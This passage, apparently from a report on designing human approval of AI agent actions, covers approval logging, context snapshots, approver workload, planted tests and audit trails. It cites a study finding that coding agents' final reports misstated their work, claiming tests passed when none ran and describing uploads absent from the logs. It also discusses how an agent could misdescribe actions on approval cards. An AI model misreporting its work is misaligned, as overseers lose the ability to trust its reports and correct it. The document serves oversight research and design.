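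2. The server logs the request and sends a notification to Alvarez's phone. The request is now pending.
3. Alvarez approves or denies it on the phone, outside the agent's interface.
4. The server logs the answer. After an approval, it issues a token to the agent. After a denial or a timeout, it returns an error.
5. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which checks it and sends the email.
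6. The firm uses the run's identifier to match the server's entries with those of the agent and the mail service.

The permission in step 1 has to be specific. In Auth0's example, an agent tries to download a customer list and attach it to an internal ticket, and the user approves a permission called "export customers". That name doesn't identify which customers are on the list or where it will go. For the press email, the permission should include the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the phone should display the recipient and let Alvarez open the file.

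CIBA is also awkward for agents that discover halfway through a task that they need approval. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a newer proposal, by some of the same draft's authors, that starts from the service the agent wants to use. The mail service would refuse the email and return a signed challenge for that specific operation. The agent would pass the challenge on, and the authorization server would obtain the approval and issue a token for that one transaction. This seems better for the record because the approval request would come from the mail service, so a confused agent would have less chance to misdescribe the email.

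### Naming the kind of decision-maker

Suppose 1,000 external emails went out last month, 950 under a standing permission and 50 after Alvarez approved them individually. If the log labels them all "approved by Alvarez", an investigator might conclude that Alvarez was overworked or careless, when the problem was a standing permission that allowed too much. Each entry therefore needs a field showing whether the approval came from a person, a standing permission, a reused decision or an automated approver.

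Current coding agents do this unevenly. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a log event in Codex, its coding agent, that shows whether a decision came from the user or from the configuration. According to a change note in *codex-otel* (2026), the code for Codex's logs, the developers added a separate label for automated approvals on 19 March. In May, *Advanced Configuration* still listed only the user and the configuration as sources. Codex exports these events only after someone turns the export on.

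Claude Code has more labels but none for its automated approver:

| What decided | Label in Claude Code | Label in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person answering this prompt | "user_temporary", "user_permanent" or "user_reject" | "user" |
| A person closing the prompt without answering | "user_abort" | None described |
| A saved rule or setting | Usually "config", but a user label in some sessions | "config" |
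| A script that the firm added | "hook" | None described |
| An automated approver | None of its own | "automated_reviewer" |

Anthropic's documentation for Cowork lists the same six labels as Claude Code.

The missing label matters because many Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode. The classifier's approvals probably appear under the catch-all label "config". Claude Code logs changes of mode, but a session that starts in auto mode may have no change to log. The "config" label can also mean that the approval prompt failed, for example by returning an invalid answer.

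The user labels can mislead too. When Claude Code runs without an interactive window, an action allowed by a rule the user saved earlier is labeled "user_permanent", the same as a choice the user has just made. If a developer saved a rule in March and a scheduled job relied on it at 3 a.m. in September, the log could seem to show the developer approving the action at 3 a.m.

Sometimes a person and a model both contribute to the decision on one action. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". If the model denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The model then reviews it again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse. If the action goes ahead, the record should contain separate entries for the model's first denial, the user's approval of the retry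 and the model's second decision.

A single click can also change who decides on later actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, some permission prompts in Claude Code offer an option that approves the current command and switches the session to auto mode. A record of that click should include both the approval and the mode change.

### What two signatures are worth

A firm may want two people to approve its riskiest actions, as EU law requires for some biometric identifications. Similarly, hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient.

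*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses performed the required double-check for roughly 50% to almost 100% of doses, depending on the setting. Even the high figures don't show that two people each worked out the right answer, because studies often counted a documented second check as adherence without measuring whether it was independent.

Suppose a child who weighs 20 kg needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart and calculates 300 mg without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse asks, "This is 300 mg, right?" and the second looks at the syringe and agrees. Both checks leave two signatures, but in the primed check, if the first nurse misread the weight, the second could easily repeat the mistake.

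The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is weak. An earlier review, which the nursing researchers cite, identified three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. These results don't show that independent checks fail, because studies defined and measured double-checking differently, but they give a company little reason to assume that a second signature makes an action safer.

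Nurses skip or rush checks partly because a colleague is hard to find, the ward is busy or the risk seems low. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) observed three English children's wards for 230 hours and found that formal medication checks didn't fit into the work. In one medicine room, a computer trolley took up so much space that two nurses working together were overcrowded. A firm that requires a second approver but gives nobody time to do it should expect similar shortcuts.

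Zhao and colleagues also note that junior nurses might hesitate to question a senior colleague. Approval software can hide the first approver's name and decision until the second has answered. It can also choose the second approver, so the first can't always pick an agreeable colleague.

For a €20,000 payment to a new supplier, each approver could open the contract separately and type in the amount and bank account. The software would compare both entries with the agent's request. The record would then contain:

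- what each approver entered, before any correction
- when each one opened the request and answered
- which documents each one opened
- whether either could see the other's name, answer or comments
- how they resolved any disagreement

Two matching entries are better evidence of checking than two clicks, although the approvers may have talked to each other first. If the firm instead gives each approver a different thing to check, each item gets only one check, and the firm shouldn't record that as a double-check.

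### Keeping the requester and the approver apart

Two approvers, however careful, are a poor safeguard if one of them stands to gain financially. Zhao mentions a common financial control in which one person makes a payment and another approves it. Similarly, a person who starts an agent or benefits from its action should not be the only one to approve that action.

Grants don't by themselves ensure that someone other than the requester approves a payment. Suppose Alvarez asks the agent to reimburse a €3,000 hotel bill, and the authorization server sends the approval request to Alvarez's phone. Alvarez signs in with a passkey and approves the exact amount. The identity, arguments and grant are all valid, but nobody other than Alvarez has checked whether the firm should pay.

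Cloudflare's sample code for multiple approvers also doesn't stop people from approving their own requests. It rejects a second approval under the same user identifier, but it never compares the approvers with the requester. Because the function accepts the identifier as text, one person could supply two identifiers and count as two approvers.

To enforce the separation, the software needs a record of who started the run, on whose behalf the agent is acting, and who wrote any standing permission the agent relies on. For a scheduled run, the starter is the person who set the schedule. If one agent started another, the record should trace the chain back to a person. The software can then refuse an approval when the approver's account matches any of these people and no one else has approved.

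Finding out who benefits is harder. Software can compare a payee's bank account with the payroll, but this check won't show that a supplier belongs to the approver's sister. For larger payments, the firm could ask approvers to declare any interest and store the answer with the approval.

A rule outside the agent should select the approver, and the record should identify that rule. In a CIBA request, the agent's software specifies which user to ask, so without such a rule, a badly designed agent could send every request to whoever approves fastest. A one-person business can't separate the requester from the approver, but it can mark the payment as self-approved and have its accountant review it afterward.

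## Recording what the approver saw

By September, the client's folder may have changed and a developer may have redesigned the approval card. To find out what Alvarez was looking at on 6 March, the firm needs a context snapshot, a fixed copy of exactly what the approver was shown. Without one, an investigator can only guess from the current version of the screen.

### Rebuilding the screen

In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the approval policy lists in advance the evidence that a reviewer must see. The software gathers that evidence, stores each item under its own hash, and records the version of the program that displayed it. For the press email, the snapshot would contain:

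- the recipient, subject and text as they appeared on the card
- the attachment's hash, and the place where the firm keeps that version of the file
- the agent's description of the request, and any warnings
- the version of the card's layout and of the program that drew it
- which parts the card showed at once, and which Alvarez had to click to open

The investigator can then check each item against its hash and load it into the March version of the card. If a developer added the recipient's address to the card in April, the current version would show an address that Alvarez never saw, so the firm has to keep old versions of the card working.

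The rebuilt view should use only stored material. If the card included search results, the same search in September might return documents that didn't exist in March.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether stored content still matched its hash, but not whether a rebuilt screen looked like the original. A small phone screen might have cut off the end of the address, for example. For its riskiest approvals, a firm could also save an image of the screen.

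### What the snapshot misses

A snapshot doesn't include evidence the approver saw elsewhere. If the client had phoned Alvarez at 15:30 and agreed to the release, or if Alvarez had the client's instructions open in a second window, the snapshot alone would make a well-informed decision look careless. An optional field for "anything else you relied on" would let Alvarez note the call at the time, which is more convincing than recalling it six months later.

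Displaying something also doesn't prove that anyone read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests from agents. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

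The snapshot therefore shows what Alvarez could have read. Recording whether Alvarez opened the attachment and the time spent on the screen gives a little more evidence of what Alvarez actually read.

### Commands and their effects

Even someone who reads every word of a prompt may not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt contributed to the problem by showing a command but not its effects. People chose which incidents to report, so these figures don't show how common such prompts are.

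In one of the paper's examples, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file called foo. Codex asks permission to run a script that checks that the file exists, makes the change and searches the result. The part that makes the change is short:

| The command | Its effect |
|---|---|
| `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` | In /home/user/foo, the first line changes from "hello" to "replaced". The second line, "world", stays the same. |

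A programmer can work out what the command means but not how much it will change, because the command would be identical if the file contained "hello" a thousand times. The prompt also included an option to allow `sed -i`, which edits files in place, without asking again, so a user thinking only of this harmless edit could have given standing permission for other edits.

Shorter commands can be harder for an approver to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

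If an agent makes its changes provisionally, software can show their effects before the user approves them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. The user sees a list of files that the agent modified, deleted or renamed, and a firm could store that list as the snapshot. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still awaiting the user's review.

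YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. A mail system can hold a finished email as a draft for the approver to inspect.

Some effects make sense only in light of earlier steps, as when an agent copies raw invoice data into a file with an innocent name and then asks to send it. The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four screens on such requests and on simpler ones, with 20 volunteers per screen:

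| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last gain may be due to chance, and there was no gain for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had much more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent rarely does anything wrong.

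The best screen quoted the user's restriction word for word. It stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and highlighted the log entries that supported this. It left the user to decide whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

### Who writes the description

Approval text can misdescribe the action that follows, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated the agent. The system that will execute the action should therefore generate the description. For example, if the mail gateway builds the approval card from the message it is about to send, the addresses on the card and the email come from the same data.

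The gateway has no record of the agent's reason for sending the message, so the agent's explanation can still be useful. The card should label the explanation as the agent's, and the snapshot should store it separately from the facts the gateway supplies.

Agents' accounts of their own work are often incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a useful report has to be short.

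The errors are more worrying than the omissions. One report read "All tests pass" when the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another described the agent uploading its changes, but the log contained no upload. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. A person who had approved the plan could wrongly conclude from such a report that the agent had followed it.

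These reports were written after the work, and the study covered only coding. But an agent that asks to merge its code often gives the same kind of account as a reason to approve. If the agent claims that the tests passed, the card should show the result from the program that ran them, or indicate that there is none.

A description from a trusted system can also be wrong. The program behind the consequence screen was supposed to detect when an action would break the user's restriction. In 120 test cases with such an action, it detected 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. An approver should see those unknowns, for example as "source of this file not established", and the snapshot should preserve them. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a false one.

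### Asking for the approver's judgment first

Before showing the agent's choice, the screen could prompt Alvarez to enter which document the firm may send to the journalist. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of step because it keeps the agent's answer from influencing the person's and leaves an audit trail. If Alvarez first answered "none" and then approved the contract, a reviewer could ask what changed.

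Recording an answer before seeing an AI recommendation seems to help people when the recommendation is wrong. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave student teachers 12 classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. One group recorded an answer before seeing each recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first, which would raise a success rate of 50% to about 66%.

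When the AI's advice was good, the group that answered before seeing it did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real harm, such as people sticking to their first answer when the AI had a better one.

A trial with doctors was less favorable to answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through difficult cases with an AI system. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by about nine percentage points. But the AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so they had relatively little bad advice to resist. An approval gate exists for the cases where the agent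 is wrong, so the misleading half of the teaching experiment is a closer match.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's analysis followed the doctor's answer, despite instructions to analyze the case independently. A firm that collects Alvarez's answer first should withhold that answer from any model that has not yet produced its own analysis.

This design suits requests where the approver can work out an answer, such as how much to pay on an invoice. It would be tedious for a developer who reviews dozens of commands a day, and few people could predict the right command anyway.

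### Typed reasons

Hospitals have years of experience with software that asks people to justify their decisions. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a duplicate prescription. If the doctor overrides the warning, many systems ask for a reason.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. In 37.7% of cases they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected", and in another 43.3% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. About 81% of the records therefore contain no reason. Doctors typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of what they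 typed was nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The doctors had some excuse, because prescriptions for hospital inpatients set off an average of more than three alerts per drug ordered. A doctor who combined several tablet strengths to make up one dose of warfarin could trigger several duplicate warnings. Pharmacists who reviewed 307 overrides for Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79% of them appropriate, but only 16 of the 37 overrides of alerts about new drug allergies. A record that reads "CCCC" doesn't help a reviewer judge whether an override was sensible or dangerous.

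Other hospitals' records contain more meaningful phrases, but the same few recur. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, "will monitor as recommended" accounted for 43.9% of 496 overrides, and the researchers judged 32% of all the overrides inappropriate. A promise to monitor was the most common reason in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, at 33%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, also lists it among the most common reasons. A doctor may sincerely intend to monitor the patient, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone did.

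A firm that requires a typed reason for every approval should expect similar results. It would do better to require one only for a few serious actions, and to ask for something a colleague can check. Approvers would find it harder to type "CCCC" in reply to "Which message from the client permits this release?" than in a box marked "Reason", and the software can confirm that the message exists. The hospital studies didn't test such questions, so the firm should read a sample of the answers after a month or two.

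### Showing uncertainty and counter-evidence

People might question a recommendation more if the screen also showed alternatives. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists and 20 cases. One group saw a single diagnosis from a language model, another saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, a third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth had no help.

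The list of alternatives did not significantly improve accuracy. When the model's top answer was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy the most, by 12.2 percentage points over no help.

However, the model made different mistakes in each format, so the groups did not see the same wrong answers. It was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on a list of alternatives, but its support for adding pages of reasoning to an approval card is weaker.

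Showing an agent's assumptions can also backfire. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

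Showing the approver a specific gap to investigate therefore seems more promising than general warnings and lists. For example, "No consent from this client on file", with a link to the client's file, gives Alvarez something to check. The snapshot should store that line and record whether Alvarez followed the link.

### Protecting the evidence

A complete snapshot of the press email would include the client's document, which the firm was supposed to protect. After a year, the approval records could hold contracts, salaries and medical details from every department in one place.

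The firm can avoid many of these copies by storing a reference consisting of the document's identifier, version number and hash. The reference has to point to the version from March, because a link to the latest version would show the investigator a different text. It works only while the document system keeps that version. If someone deletes the file, the hash can't restore the text, but it can still confirm that a copy found elsewhere, such as in the journalist's inbox, matches the one Alvarez approved.

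Hashes don't hide short, predictable information. Anyone who obtains the hash of a phone number can hash each possible number until one matches. For such values, the firm should use a hash that also depends on a secret key, or leave the value in its original system and store only a reference to it.

Redaction can change what the record seems to show. If the card displayed only the last four digits of a bank account, the snapshot should contain only those four digits, since that is all the approver saw. If the firm blacks out a name before giving the record to an outside reviewer, it should mark the gap as a later redaction. Otherwise the reviewer might think Alvarez approved an email with the name missing. The redacted copy will have a different hash, so the firm should keep the original's hash alongside it. The software should remove passwords and access keys before they reach either the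 card or the snapshot.

Most people who consult the record need only the decision, the recipient and the hashes. The firm can allow only a few investigators to open the snapshots, and it can log each time one of them does.

The agent should have no access to the stored snapshots either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. If the agent can read the firm's snapshot folder, it may find the same files that an approver refused to let it open.

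## Recording workload and testing whether approvers pay attention

The context snapshot might show that Alvarez could have opened the attachment with one click, but it would not show that another 34 requests were waiting or that Alvarez approved the email after seven seconds. The firm needs to record both facts to judge whether Alvarez had a fair chance to review the email. It also has to test its approvers to find out whether they would notice a bad request.

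### Recording the pressure on the approver

Software can record about two-thirds of the useful fields by itself. The values in this example are invented.

| Field | Press email | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Time the agent made the request | 15:21:10 | Software |
| Time the request appeared on the screen | 15:39:58 | Software |
| Time of the decision | 15:40:05 | Software |
| Other requests waiting | 34 | Software |
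| Decisions already made that session | 112 | Software |
| Deadline | The request expires at 16:00 | Software, or emails if a person set the deadline |
| Output target | 40 decisions an hour | Performance plans and managers' emails |
| Other duties | Covering for a sick colleague | Staffing records |
| Cost of rejecting | A compulsory explanation, and complaints from the sales team | The saved version of the screen, and interviews |

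The software should record the first two times in separate fields. If the firm kept only the time of the request, Alvarez would seem to have spent 19 minutes on the email. The software should also log whether the approval window was in front, since a request can stay open behind a spreadsheet all afternoon.

Documents are more reliable evidence of output targets than managers' accounts, as the performance reviews at Bank of America showed. The social consequences of rejecting rarely appear in any document, so someone has to ask approvers what happens when they say no. Asking every few months is better than waiting for an incident, after which people have reasons to remember things differently.

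The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and the authority to pause the whole system without risk of reprisal. A firm that sets a workload limit should store it with approvers' actual workloads, so that a reader can see when an approver exceeded it.

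### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful approver rejects nine of the harmful requests and, out of caution, 2% of the harmless ones. A careless approver rejects 3% of all requests at random without reading any.

| | Careful approver | Random approver (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, out of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
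| Harmless requests rejected, out of 990 | 19.8 | 29.7 |
| Total rejected | 28.8 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |

The two approvers have almost identical approval rates, but one stops nearly all the harm and the other has a 74% chance of stopping none of it. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users can't show by itself which approver they resemble.

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, which could be a sign that they have stopped thinking critically. But if rejections fall from 3% to 1%, the agent may have improved. Setting a minimum rejection rate would make matters worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject harmless requests at random.

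Reading the rejected requests helps more. About 31% of the requests the careful approver rejected were harmful, compared with 1% of those the random approver rejected, and there are only about 30 to read for each approver.

Finding what an approver missed takes more work. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of a decision log. The random approver let through almost 10 harmful requests, so a 10% sample would contain about one of them on average and none 36% of the time. The reviewer would also have to recognize the harmful request among nearly 100 others.

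### What decision times can show

Decision time is an unreliable measure of attention, though it is easy to collect. An approver's 90 seconds on an email might include a phone call about something else, and seven seconds might be enough if Alvarez had read the contract that morning. Fast decisions can also be normal for the job. Airport security officers decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

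Very short times are more informative because they can rule out a proper review. Nobody can read a ten-page contract in two seconds, and if the log also shows that Alvarez never opened the file, Alvarez didn't review it on that screen. Earlier reading might explain one such approval, but it can't plausibly explain thousands of them, like those at Cigna.

Changes over time can also justify a closer look. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers may be faster because they have gained experience, but they may also have stopped expecting to find problems. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people decided more quickly that no target was present when targets became rare.

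Approvers who know they are being timed can open a request, check their messages for 30 seconds and then click Approve. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Disabling the Approve button for the first ten seconds would have a similar problem, because people could wait without reading. In laboratory searches for rare targets, forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

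A firm can recheck approvals that took very little time, but it should not set a minimum time and treat every approval above it as properly reviewed.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

A planted test gives a more direct answer, because the firm knows in advance that the approver should reject the request. Airports have long tested their staff this way. Their software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer then learns whether they found it, and the airport calculates the share of these planted images that each officer detects. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum share have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

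Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, reported that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. But when 51 officers rated the realism of a sample of 600, the researchers found, after adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In one, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% of those in which it had added one to a bag.

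If officers recognize the fakes, the 88% overstates the share of real weapons they would find. They might even learn to look for signs of editing. An approver could likewise learn to spot test emails if every one came from an unfamiliar client or arrived on a Monday morning.

Tests may also improve attention, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In experiments, making targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not consistently change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated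 the average.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in only 10% of the real trials. Mixing in trials that always contained a target raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

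However, in another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters in the planted trials became no better at finding the other. If a firm plants only wrong email addresses, its approvers might therefore check addresses carefully but overlook wrong attachments.

Finding a letter on a screen is also much simpler than judging whether a client agreed to release a document, so the gain may not carry over to approvals. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

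Planted tests can also affect the attention they are meant to measure. If a firm adds 20 tests to 1,000 requests that include 10 harmful ones, its approvers see 30 bad requests instead of 10. This may make them more alert, which is good for safety, but the firm can't assume they would do as well after the tests stopped.

### Running a planted test

Suppose the firm wants to know whether its approvers would notice an email going to the wrong address. It could run the test as follows:

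1. **Choose a fault.** The tester writes a request to send a contract to an address that differs by one letter from the client's. The tester records why the request deserves rejection, and a colleague who does the same job confirms that an approver could find the fault from the screen. Past incidents are a good source of other faults.
2. **Make sure nothing can run.** The tester uses an invented client and a dummy attachment. The program that sends emails keeps a list of test identifiers and refuses to act on them. Before the test goes live, the tester clicks Approve in a copy of the system and checks that no email leaves.
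3. **Hide the answer.** The list of tests stays where neither the approvers nor the agent can read it.
4. **Insert the request at a random time.** Some tests should come late in a session, when the approver has already made many decisions.
5. **Record the response.** The software stores the decision, the time it took and the pressure fields.
6. **Reveal the test at once.** Otherwise, an approver who spots the fault might spend an hour tracing a client who doesn't exist. If the approver clicked "always allow", the software discards that permission.
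7. **Label the record.** The entry stays in the log, marked as a test, so that nobody later counts it as a real request.

In its coding study, Anthropic changed only the text of an existing prompt, which was safe in a test environment. In a firm's live system, the false text would hide a real action, which the approver would then allow or block without seeing it. Firms can avoid this by sending a separate request with no action attached.

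The EDPS recommends regular tests of this kind, provided they don't affect individuals or make operators' work worse. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests a variation in *Human review*. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the tester gives the reviewer deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. For example, if Alvarez rejected a test email, the screen could show a false message that the client had consented by phone, and a good approver would ask for evidence.

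How often to test depends on the workload. If one request in 50 is a test, someone who decides 200 requests a week will get four tests a week and reach 20 tests in five weeks. Someone who approves five payments a week would need almost four years. The firm could instead give that person an occasional exercise with a batch of practice requests, although people who know they are in an exercise will probably be more careful than usual.

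Approvers should get feedback after tests but not after ordinary requests. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward answering "nothing there" when they received feedback after every decision. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only after the planted trials. Likewise, the firm should explain what was wrong with a test email but shouldn't display "Correct!" each time Alvarez approves a harmless email.

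### Scoring the results

Suppose Alvarez rejects 17 of 20 planted requests, a detection rate of 85%. With so few tests, luck has a large effect on the score. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.85), n is the number of tests (20), and z is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, which gives limits of about 64% and 95%. Alvarez might miss as few as one bad request in 20, or more than one in three.

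A colleague who rejects 14 of 20 scores 70%, with an interval of 48% to 85%. The two intervals overlap so much that the firm has no good reason to conclude Alvarez is the better approver. If ten approvers together reject 170 of 200 tests, the interval narrows to between 79% and 89%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the formula treats the 200 results as independent, even though some come from the same person.

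A single miss is weak evidence of inattention, because an approver who catches 90% of bad requests still has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a sensible response to one miss, but retraining makes sense only after a pattern of misses.

The firm also has to count wrongly rejected requests, because someone who rejected everything would score 100% on the tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which people found more rare targets when bursts of frequent ones were mixed into the search, but also raised more false alarms. A colleague can estimate the number of wrong rejections by reviewing a sample of the real requests that approvers rejected.

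The scores are more useful when read with the pressure fields. Suppose the team catches 90 of 100 tests when fewer than 20 requests are waiting, and 60 of 100 when 20 or more are waiting. The firm would then have some evidence from its own staff for where to limit the number of waiting requests. Busy periods may differ in other ways, so the firm should check whether detection improves after it imposes the limit.

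### The objection that this is surveillance

Recording how fast people work and secretly testing them is workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both practices, but they acknowledge this and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Cigna timed its doctors' decisions, so those doctors had reason to worry about such reuse.

A French case gives some idea of the legal limits. In December 2023, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million, partly over data from warehouse workers' handheld scanners. One indicator flagged workers who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled in December 2025 that this indicator was lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse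 monitoring*. The indicator was meant to find storage errors and didn't require anyone to work at a certain speed.

The court still upheld €15 million of the penalty, mainly because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every quality and productivity indicator for 31 days. Amazon also did not contest the finding that it had failed to properly inform temporary workers about its staff privacy policy.

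The ruling concerned warehouses, so it doesn't settle what a firm may do with approvers. By analogy, though, a flag that sends a two-second approval back for another look is easier to defend than a ranking of employees by average decision time. The firm may need to keep the time of each decision for years as part of the sign-off record, but that doesn't justify keeping a running profile of each employee for as long. The firm could restrict access to the individual records and delete the personal statistics after a few weeks, once someone has used them.

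Labor law can add further limits. In Germany, for example, a works council (a body elected by employees) has a say in whether and how an employer introduces technology that monitors staff performance. Wherever the firm operates, it should tell approvers, including temporary staff, that it runs planted tests, what it records and who sees the results. It doesn't have to tell them when a test will happen.

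Management usually needs only the team's results, which are more precise than one person's score. If managers don't see individual scores, approvers have less reason to fear for their jobs, and so less reason to game the tests or warn each other about them. Each approver can still see their own results.

But a team average can hide someone who approves everything. If nine approvers each catch 95% of their tests and the tenth catches none, the team still scores 85.5%. Airports check each officer's score partly for this reason, and a missed bomb is serious enough to justify it. A firm could let one person outside the approvers' line of management see individual scores, and allow that person to step in only when bad luck is unlikely to explain a low score. For someone who catches 0 of 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 0% to 16%.

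That person should check the pressure fields before recommending retraining. If the approver misses tests only when 50 requests are waiting, the firm should change the workload first.

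## Keeping a record that outsiders can check

By September, someone at the firm could have changed the record of the press email to make the approval look more careful, and the client has no reason to take the firm's word that nobody did. A hash chain can expose such a change, but only if someone outside the firm holds part of the evidence. It can't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them or that none were missing. An outsider can check those things only against a record of the same events that neither the agent nor its harness wrote.

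### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each log entry stores a hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, uses a formula that amounts to:

hash stored in entry N = SHA-256(the whole of entry N − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character fingerprint. The software first has to write out the fields in a fixed order and format, because even an extra space would change the result. A run of the agent that ended with the press email might produce these three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

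| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this whole entry |
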